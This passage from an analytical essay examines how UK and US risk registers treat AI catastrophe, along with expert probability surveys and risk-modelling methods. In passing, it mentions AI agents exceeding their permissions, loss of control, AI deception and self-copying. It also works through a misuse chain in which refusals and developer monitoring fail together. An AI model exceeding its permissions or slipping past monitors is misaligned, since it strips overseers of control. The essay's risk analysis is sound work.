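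The cap already affects real entries. In the 2026 edition, a pandemic and a failure of the water supply have the same scores, 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. About 34 million people could fall ill in the pandemic scenario, and if 1 percent of them died, that would be roughly 345,000 deaths. A long water failure would be a grave emergency, but it is hard to see how it could kill nearly that many people. A hospital manager can rightly take the shared score as a reason to prepare for both, but a finance ministry would make a serious mistake if it used the score to divide money between them.

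The lowest likelihood band is also open-ended. A 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies would get the same likelihood and impact scores as a 1 in a billion chance, although the first means 69,000 expected deaths and the second means less than one. An AI extinction scenario might well fall in this corner of the matrix, where the scores are least informative about expected harm.

Officials also score mainly the harm within the UK, even for events that happen abroad. For a catastrophe that killed everyone on Earth, this would leave out more than 99 percent of the deaths. A national government may reasonably put its own residents first, but if every government counts only deaths among its own residents, each will underestimate the benefit of paying for prevention that protects all of them.

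The UK defends its matrix on the grounds that it has to show very different risks in one picture. Officials also give each score a confidence rating and show its range of uncertainty. None of this requires a ceiling at 1,000 deaths, and a few more levels would be easy to add. The extra levels would help only where the likelihood estimates deserved some trust, because a longer scale would also let a poorly supported guess about a huge disaster rise to the top of the list.

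In *Assumptions, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic/Existential Risk* (Risk Analysis, 2023), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson examined how far the results of national risk assessments depend on their assumptions. Using a demonstration set of risks, they varied the time horizon, the discount rate (which reduces the weight of future harm), the choice of scenario and the decision rule. These assumptions changed how the risks appeared and so how a government would rank them. Boyd and Wilson also examined global catastrophic and existential risks, which such assessments seldom include. Even when they counted only harm to people alive at the time and applied substantial discount rates, these risks mattered far more than their absence from the registers would suggest.

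Boyd and Wilson's conservative assumptions answer the common objection that large risks look important only to people who give great weight to future generations. They don't settle the matter for AI, because the calculation still needs a probability, which experts dispute. The result is stronger for hazards such as supervolcanoes, whose frequency geologists can estimate. Boyd and Wilson wanted governments to discuss their assumptions openly with experts and the public before ranking risks.

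### AI as a chronic risk

The UK register covers acute risks, the government's term for discrete, time-limited events that need an emergency response. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, as climate change and antibiotic resistance do. The register last included chronic risks in 2020. When officials separated the two categories, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) listed AI among the subjects still under examination and cited uncertainty about its "transformative impact".

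The UK government published the separate assessment, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in 2025. It covers 26 risks but does not score their probability, on the grounds that probabilistic methods work less well for systemic and enduring problems. The analysts instead reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. As a result, AI has no position in the national ranking, and readers cannot use these documents to compare it with a flood or a pandemic.

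The AI entry focuses on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. It covers biased outputs, tampering with training data, disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks, lost jobs, energy use, and the possibility that AI might help someone design a biological weapon. The longer-term uncertainties it lists are the effect on employment and a possible arms race between countries. Its opening definition mentions that progress may outpace safety measures, but the entry does not discuss people losing control of AI systems.

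The analysts left out loss of control, although it would have fit the rules of this assessment more easily than those of any other published one. They did not have to estimate probabilities, so they could have described the scenario as one possible future among others. The UK government advises organisations that use the analysis to look 20 years ahead and beyond, and to start with an exercise in which "nothing is rejected as too improbable", though it also warns them against overly dystopian thinking.

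AI enters the acute register indirectly, as an amplifier of existing threats. Departments have to show how chronic risks make acute events worse, and the 2026 guide explains that AI can automate cyber attacks, speed them up and make them easier for less skilled attackers. Defence Online (2026) reports that the government added seven risks in the new edition: interference in democracy, disruption of the criminal justice system, damage to the gas network, a cyber attack on water infrastructure, a broad digital failure, a cyber attack on data infrastructure, and disruption of data infrastructure. None of them is an AI system acting outside human control, and the 2025 list had no such entry either. The public edition does not list some highly sensitive risks individually, so the classified version may contain more.

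The chronic category suits the gradual form of the danger, in which institutions hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back, but not an AI agent that spreads through computer networks and disables services within hours. The government already lists climate change as a chronic risk and gives the floods and heatwaves that it makes worse their own acute entries and scores. AI could have both kinds of entry too.

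### The defence that other bodies cover AI

In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include scenarios of AI loss of control. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not say whether it would, but replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. In March Kanishka Narayan, a minister in that department, said that the government's AI Security Institute was working on cyber misuse, chemical and biological risks, and the autonomous capabilities of AI systems.

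These answers are the best evidence against the claim that British planners overlooked the danger, because they show that some part of the government has selected the scenario. But Jarvis did not disclose how likely the department considers the scenario, how much harm it expects or how anyone would respond. Unless officials convert the department's ratings of likelihood and harm to the national scale, ministers dividing money between flood defences and AI safety have no common measure for comparing the two risks.

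There is a reasonable case for this division of labour. The government writes the national register for people who plan for emergencies, such as hospital managers, fire services and utility companies. Unlike an institute that tests models, they can't make an AI model safer. Officials choose a representative set of risks rather than listing every danger, and build general capabilities for the consequences that many of those risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. For example, a working generator helps a hospital in a power cut whether the cause is a storm, a foreign state or an AI agent.

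Relying on general emergency capabilities works for AI incidents that resemble ordinary disasters. It works less well for larger ones, because it depends on functioning institutions and an eventual return to normal life. A permanent loss of control over AI would leave no recovery to plan for, so prevention matters far more than response, and it makes sense for specialists rather than ambulance services to take the lead.

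National risk planning has a gap for serious AI incidents that are worse than an ordinary power cut but fall short of permanent catastrophe. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that work was under way on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It warned that a major incident could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle, and that responding would require new expertise and capabilities. The government also promised to explore whether the rules accompanying its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should protect essential services from loss of control, and how organisations could report near misses.

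If an AI incident needs new capabilities, the government can no longer rely fully on the argument that preparing for other disasters with similar consequences is enough. An incident that unfolds quickly and needs an emergency response also fits the government's own definition of an acute risk. The Cabinet Office made its announcement three months after the 2026 register came out in July, so the register may reflect what officials knew when they wrote it. They can now revise the underlying assessment whenever new evidence appears. If they continue to leave out serious AI incidents, they will be neglecting them by their own rule. It is harder to call leaving out extinction neglect, because the register exists to guide response and responders could do little about extinction.

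### The United States: RAND's assessment without a ranking

The US Congress, by contrast, passed an Act in 2022 that specifically requested an assessment of global catastrophic risks, including very unlikely ones. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which RAND produced for the Department of Homeland Security, examines six hazards over the next 30 years, whereas the UK's longest assessment period is five years. The RAND team gave likelihoods where it could but chose not to centre the assessment on probabilities. Its findings for five of the hazards show how difficult it is to estimate likelihoods.

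| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of an asteroid about 3 km wide | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Supervolcanic eruption | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions occur, weaker on timing and global effects |
| Global warming above 4°C | Estimated at under 1% | Robust for the near term, less certain for later decades |
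| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |

Past asteroid impacts are a fair guide to future ones because politics doesn't affect them. The risks of nuclear war and AI depend on human decisions, which can change the level of risk quickly. An estimate that runs from negligible to over 80 percent is also too wide to rank nuclear war against other risks, and the team had even less information about AI.

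Willis and colleagues wrote that AI could amplify the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, destabilise governments and economies, and possibly leave humans disempowered. They concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole had risen in recent years and would probably rise further, but they were too uncertain about AI to say with any confidence how much its risk was changing.

The team recommends developing plans and strategies when adequate evidence supports the risk assessment. Its own list of countermeasures shows the appeal of this rule. Under response and recovery, the team listed sharing observations and warnings for supervolcanoes, but "not applicable" for AI, because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. Planners who don't know what they would be responding to could easily spend money on the wrong equipment and then believe they were prepared. The team did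 list several options for preventing AI risks, including human oversight of high-risk decisions, the ability to withdraw a system that goes wrong, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist.

However, the rule favours hazards that scientists have measured well over hazards that may be more dangerous. Scientists know enough about large asteroids for governments to plan for them, although one strikes only about once in 10 million years. An AI catastrophe could be a thousand times as likely and still not qualify. If the catastrophe itself were the first convincing evidence, planning under this rule would start too late.

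Willis and colleagues partly meet this objection by also recommending federally funded research to reduce the uncertainty, and planning methods adapted to uncertainty that research cannot remove. Taken together, their recommendations do not neglect AI, but a government would neglect it if it used the evidence rule to justify waiting and did not fund the research. The team did not specify how much evidence is adequate, but there is more now than in 2024. The AI incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 give planners concrete cases of agents exceeding their permissions. These cases are enough to start planning for similar incidents on a larger scale, but not to plan a response to human disempowerment.

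### The US register and the ban on speculative scenarios

The United States is also preparing a register. In March 2025, the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) directed officials to coordinate its development within 240 days, by mid-November. The register must quantify "natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure, related systems and the people who use them. The figures are meant to inform federal budget priorities, the intelligence agencies, and investment by states and private companies. Omitting a risk could therefore matter more than in the UK, where the register mainly helps practitioners prepare. In June 2026, the White House still described the register as yet to be implemented.

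An AI catastrophe would not fit easily into the register the order describes. A system that escapes control because of a training error is not a natural hazard, and it is malign only if that word includes harm nobody intended. A gradual AI catastrophe need not damage any infrastructure, and might even depend on infrastructure working very well. The order also requires numerical estimates, which RAND could not responsibly supply for AI.

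The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) further limits which risks officials consider by calling on them to quantify risk through realistic assessments rather than "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". It does not define these words or apply them to AI, which it treats only as a technology to build and adopt.

The phrase reflects a sensible concern. Vivid stories can inflate people's estimates of risk, and an agency that funds protection against every imaginable disaster will have less money for the floods and fires that happen every year. The strategy calls for clear metrics so that taxpayers can see what they get for their money. However, the phrase combines two different tests, the size of an event ("extreme") and the evidence for it ("speculative"). A supervolcanic eruption would be extreme, but geologists know that such eruptions happen and roughly how often.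 Excluding it because of its size would conflict with the strategy's aim of directing effort where it has the greatest value, since size is part of what makes prevention valuable.

Some sceptics would call AI extinction scenarios speculative, which is a fairer objection. But a risk is not small just because the estimate of it is weak, and officials who left these scenarios out of a register that guides budgets would in practice be treating their probability as zero. They could instead list them with a wide probability range, or with no number and an explanation, as the 2022 Act allows.

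The Act and the strategy apply to different documents, so officials could comply with both. AI catastrophe would then appear in a report to Congress at least once every ten years but not in the register that influences annual spending. Other agencies' reports would not necessarily cover it either. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), published by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, has a section on AI but focuses mainly on threats in the coming year.

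The United States may also be giving up the general emergency capabilities that Britain relies on for dangers missing from its list. The White House believes this all-hazards approach has "reached the limit of its utility" and wants targeted investment in identified risks instead. That could be more efficient for hazards that officials have measured properly, but it makes leaving one out more dangerous, because officials would have no specific plan for an unlisted danger and less general preparation to fall back on.

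## Expert estimates of the probability and the case against using them

A risk register needs a likelihood for each risk, and when there are no past cases to count, planners usually ask experts. For an AI catastrophe by 2030, published estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 5. Much of that gap comes from what the researchers counted as a catastrophe, whom they asked and how they put the question, but some of it is real disagreement.

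### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants answer anonymously, read the other answers and the reasons for them, and can then revise their own. A team from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three. The survey covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

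The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. This threshold is far lower than the death of 10 percent of humanity, and a financial crash caused by AI could meet it without killing anyone.

Experts estimated the probability of catastrophe under two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and companies continue their existing practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in this scenario. Under "pragmatic mitigations", governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The estimates for all 24 risks were lower in this scenario, but none was below 5 percent.

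| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent) also stayed above 10 percent with mitigations. The experts therefore expected ordinary precautions to roughly halve the danger from the worst risks. But Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations in a single sentence, so the experts may have pictured very different policies.

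The risk in the fourth row is closest to the loss-of-control argument, but it is not among the five the study ranks as most severe. False information ranks fifth, with a 12.8 percent chance of catastrophe. The study ranks risks by average severity on a scale from 1 to 5, where a catastrophe counts for only one point more than a "severe" harm. The UK register's impact scale has a similar flaw, and both rankings show little about the most extreme outcomes.

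It is tempting to combine the 18 risks into one figure. If each had a 10 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85, or about 85 percent

In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining the estimates because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. A pandemic engineered with AI's help, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Unless the risks are assumed to be independent, the estimates imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than 21.5 percent, the highest single estimate. Even that is far above the risk regulators accept in industries such as aviation, so it matters how reliable the estimate is.

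### What selection and wording do to the numbers

The panel consisted of people who work on AI risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions risk staff at banks, researchers at the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and national policymakers. The team tracked responses for two of its four recruitment channels, where it invited 826 people and 163 completed the survey. Others volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than experts in general, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in.

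A modest difference in willingness to answer can change the result a lot. Suppose that 100 experts receive an invitation, with invented numbers:

Everyone answers: 20 experts say 30% and 80 say 2%, so the average is 7.6%  
Half of the worried and an eighth of the others answer: 10 say 30% and 10 say 2%, so the average is 16%

The response rate in the second case is 20 percent, the same as in the study's two tracked channels. Nobody knows whether worried experts were in fact more willing to take part.

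The estimates also depend on which average is reported. If nine people put a risk at 1 percent and a tenth person puts it at 90 percent, the mean is 9.9 percent and the median is 1 percent. The Delphi figures are means, and the experts disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Most other surveys of AI risk publish medians, and the Delphi medians would probably have been lower than the means.

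The answer form may also have pushed the estimates up. Even with mitigations, the experts gave toxic content at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Some may have been thinking of civil wars, which the form gave as an example. But a form with five boxes also encourages people to put a few points in each, and a few points in the last box are enough for a 5 percent estimate.

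Wording can have a much larger effect. In a survey of the public linked to a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 percent. The researchers then asked again, this time giving examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asking people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold drop. Neither answer is obviously right, since the percentage format may have raised people's estimates and the examples may have lowered them.

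An employee of the organisers, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, because most of the experts had already formed views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with odds. That is plausible, and it is a reason to give more weight to forecasts that people have defended over several months than to figures from a quick poll.

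### Superforecasters and AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran that tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and tried to change one another's minds. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
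|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Part of the gap reflected different views about when advanced AI would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, so most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do.

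Selection may explain some of the remaining difference between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates. Across all the subjects in the tournament, 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. This doesn't show which group was right, because people may join such a movement after finding its arguments convincing. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about the risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent.

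The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel called LEAP. In the panel's ninth wave, between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI is to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median estimates of 62 percent for experts, 70 percent for superforecasters and 35 percent for the public.

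Here the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts, so their low forecasts in 2022 don't look like general complacency about AI. At least on these questions, the two groups roughly agree about serious accidents and attacks, but they disagree about whether such harm could grow until it kills a large share of humanity.

These answers also allow a rough check on the Delphi study. Assuming that a severe event does occur, both groups gave it a 1 in 4 chance of happening by 2031. If that condition means an event by 2050, the experts' forecast for 2031 is:

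0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16, or about 16 percent

The Delphi experts gave each of several single risks a higher probability than this by 2030, even though their threshold was a million deaths rather than 50. They also counted intangible harm, which LEAP did not, so the two sets of estimates don't strictly contradict each other, but the comparison suggests that the Delphi figures are somewhat high.

For a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years, LEAP asked for forecasts under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

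| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each row assumes one scenario, so neither gives an overall probability. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would estimate 6 percent by 2100. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with about 30 percent in the slow one. Optimists and pessimists agreed that speed matters because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before any disaster reached the 10 percent threshold.

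Even in the rapid scenario, the medians for 2050 and 2100 are no higher than those AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress, although the median for 2030 is almost three times as high. The panels had different members, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But expert forecasts of mass death by 2050 or 2100 are not obviously higher after four years of faster progress than most people expected.

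### Why a good record on AI progress settles little

Forecasts about the speed of AI progress can be checked, and most underestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

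Todd included his own mistaken forecasts. He had expected AI to score 32 percent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a bullish forecast at the time, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

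Earlier results from the 2022 tournament support the same conclusion. Superforecasters had given AI systems a 2.3 percent chance of achieving the gold-medal performance they reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and experts had given them 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Foreseeing fast AI progress does not make someone right about catastrophe, because the two questions need different knowledge. Forecasters can extend trends in benchmark scores and revenue, whereas a forecast of catastrophe depends on what goals AI systems acquire, whether people notice trouble and how governments react. In Carlsmith's argument, faster progress bears mainly on the first two of six premises. Forecasters in the tournament also overestimated some changes, expecting green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did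 and carbon capture to grow faster than it did.

Once 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, the institute tested whether forecasters' short-run accuracy was correlated with their beliefs about long-run risk. It found almost no correlation, and superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting within their own fields.

The errors about pace count against the lowest forecasts only to the extent that those forecasts relied on slow progress. As a rough measure of that reliance, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled when they assumed advanced AI by 2070, but it was still only 1 percent.

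### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Some critics think governments should not use any of these estimates of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a government must be able to justify to its citizens any restriction on what they may build or publish, and that a probability cannot justify a restriction unless it rests on a sound method. If someone announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to provide such evidence and think all three fail for AI.

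Inductive estimates of risk rely on similar past cases. Car insurers can make them because they have records of many comparable drivers. For extinction from AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. None of these tells us much about whether people could build superintelligence or would lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a perfect comparison group, but they think extinction from AI is much further from past experience than even surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

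Theory can sometimes replace past cases as the basis for estimating a probability. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. They can extend that relationship to large asteroids and use physics to work out how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, the unknowns are technological progress and government decisions, which follow no comparable law. Forecasters have estimated how much computing power human-level AI might need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates can't be used to predict whether people could control it.

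That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Their written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as that AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. Training improves forecasts of elections and wars but can't make up for missing evidence.

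The case against using expert estimates is strongest for extinction and weakens as the harm gets smaller. Industrial accidents and cyberattacks are reasonable comparisons for an AI failure that kills 50 people. Some steps towards a larger disaster are also observable, such as agents exceeding their permissions, which OpenAI has disclosed. Researchers who build formal risk models try to use such evidence one step at a time.

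Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and because a high estimate can signal loyalty in some circles. They deliberately set aside reasons why forecasters might estimate too low, because they think those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. This is a defensible rule about who must justify a policy, but it doesn't show that the true risk is low.

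If governments must use a forecast, Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer one from the superforecasters over one from the AI experts, because trained forecasters had usually done better in earlier research. The tournament results published later have weakened that advice, because neither group was clearly more accurate.

### Why rare-event forecasts are hard to score

Good weather forecasters prove themselves within months because it rains often. Suppose that one forecaster puts a yearly risk at 1 percent and another at 0.1 percent. A year without the event is slightly more likely under the second forecast:

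0.999 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.009

That is hardly any evidence. To favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1, the non-events have to build up:

(0.999 ÷ 0.99)^330 ≈ 20

This would take about 330 independent years. A single catastrophe would favour the higher forecast by 10 to 1, but by then it would be too late to plan. The years also would not be independent, because the same technology and institutions carry over from one to the next.

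In Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the problem, an evaluator compares two forecasters using only their general track records. Both forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1 percent. Few events are that unlikely, and chance affects the scores on all the others, so an evaluator using a common scoring rule would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to identify the better forecaster. A person could exaggerate small risks a thousandfold and keep an excellent record.

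The same rule severely penalizes the opposite mistake, with an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to an event that then happens. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to lean towards a higher estimate. However, nobody will score a forecast of extinction in 2100 this way, and it is unclear whether the habit carries over to such forecasts.

As a substitute, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast. Those who did this best gave lower risks. Among superforecasters, the top fifth put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for all superforecasters. But the superforecasters' advantage on this test came from predicting other superforecasters, and they may have just known their colleagues well, since they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

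AI forecasting does not solve the problem yet. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but it is still unknown how far that skill extends to unusual ones.

### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is that planners rely on probabilities even when they refuse to state them. A government that spends nothing on a risk acts as though the risk were too small to justify any available measure. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the government is only declining to impose burdens it can't justify. That is a good argument against a ban on AI development, which would restrict many people, but a weaker one against a research budget, since governments routinely fund research on uncertain questions.

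A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend that claim separately, and it needs its own evidence, because the unreliability of forecasts doesn't support it.

Another reply is that a wide range of estimates can still guide a choice. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a measure would halve its probability. The measure is worth its cost if the probability without it is above the measure's cost divided by $5 trillion. The last two columns show the results of this test for the 2022 medians for a catastrophe by 2050.

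| Cost of the measure | Worthwhile if the risk is above | Superforecasters (0.73%) | AI experts (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.02% | Yes | Yes |
| $100 billion | 2% | No | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 20% | No | No |

The two groups disagree only about the middle row. The cost of the catastrophe and the effect of the measure are invented, and a higher cost would lower every threshold. The effect of a real safety measure may also be as hard to estimate as the risk. But the example shows that planners can sometimes decide without settling which experts are right.

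The tournament's participants behaved in much this way. Hadshar reports that when the institute asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters did this even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. They may have thought work on AI risk was underfunded.

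Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this reply. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The remaining dispute is over expensive or restrictive measures that only a high probability would justify. They are right that current forecasts are a weak basis for those measures.

A risk register entry requires less precision. On the UK's scale, the LEAP experts' forecasts for 2030 would put a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity in the lowest likelihood band if AI progress is slow, and on the border between the second and third bands if it is rapid. Officials could publish that range with a low confidence rating, which would give readers more information than leaving the risk out.

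### How the chance of error limits a very low estimate

Some sceptics believe the probability is so small that even a wide range would not matter. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain why such a claim is hard to support, using the safety of particle accelerators as their main example. Like Bostrom in his warning about very small numbers, they argue that the chance that an analysis is wrong limits how much it can reassure anyone.

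If an argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious error, and a 1 percent risk of disaster if it does, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000. Lowering the original estimate to one in a trillion would make almost no difference. The risk from a flawed argument would fall to one in a billion only if the chance of a serious error were 1 in 10 million, which is a very demanding standard for any argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

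The superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2030, one in a million, may be too low. One of the main arguments for low forecasts in the tournament was that sufficiently advanced AI would not arrive in time, but AI has since progressed faster than superforecasters predicted. If there was a 1 percent chance that this argument was wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction if it was, the risk would be 1 in 100,000, ten times their estimate. They may already have allowed for such errors, since a forecast is supposed to include every source of doubt.

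The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. Suppose that someone's argument implies a 95 percent chance of extinction, but there is a 20 percent chance that the argument is flawed and the risk would then be 5 percent:

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77, or 77 percent

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasters must allow for mistakes in their own models, but add that no model can give the probability that it is itself wrong, so the corrected figure is always partly a guess. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who puts the risk at one in a billion, but it does not help to choose between the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the AI experts' 3 percent.

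## Building estimates from scenarios, risk models and insurance pricing

Engineers regularly estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened. They break the accident into steps and estimate each step, rather than asking experts for one number. This works because the steps are often far more common than the accident. For example, engineers can learn how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail without observing a meltdown. Carlsmith similarly split his argument about AI into premises, but he had to rely mostly on judgement to estimate each one.

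Engineers call the method probabilistic risk assessment. Its first large-scale use was a study of reactor accidents that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). The engineers start by naming a hazard, such as a broken coolant pipe. They draw an event tree forwards from it, with one branch for each way that events could go: the emergency pump starts or doesn't, and the containment building holds or doesn't. For each failure in the event tree, they draw a fault tree backwards to its possible causes. With invented numbers, the pump fails if it is faulty (1 in 1,000), or if the power is out (1 in 100) and the backup generator also fails (1 in 50):

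Pump fails: 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0012  
Radiation escapes: 0.001 pipe breaks a year × 0.0012 × 0.1 (containment fails) ≈ 1 in 8 million a year

A full assessment adds up thousands of such paths.

### A misuse chain with invented numbers

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed formula for AI misuse. It multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. The example below splits the last probability into three parts.

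| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| An AI system can seriously help with a mass-casualty attack | 50% |
| Someone tries to use it for one in a given year | 20% |
| The system fails to refuse | 5% |
| The developer's monitoring fails to catch the attempt | 5% |
| The attack succeeds | 10% |

0.50 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.000025, or 1 in 40,000 a year

This calculation assumes that monitoring works as well on requests that got past the refusal as on any others, but a well-disguised request may get past both safeguards. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two steps each fail 5 percent of the time. Both fail 0.25 percent of the time if the failures are independent, but about 1.67 percent of the time with a correlation measured in AI security agents. The same correlation in the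 misuse chain would raise the risk to about 1 in 6,000 a year. If monitoring failed every time the refusal did, the risk would be 1 in 2,000 a year, twenty times the original estimate.

Correlation can also help a system that needs every part to work. In the same example, it lowers the chance that at least one step fails from 9.75 to 8.33 percent. But it hurts when one safeguard is supposed to back up another. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) warns that a figure calculated by assuming independence looks reassuring, and that the calculation does not show when the assumption is false.

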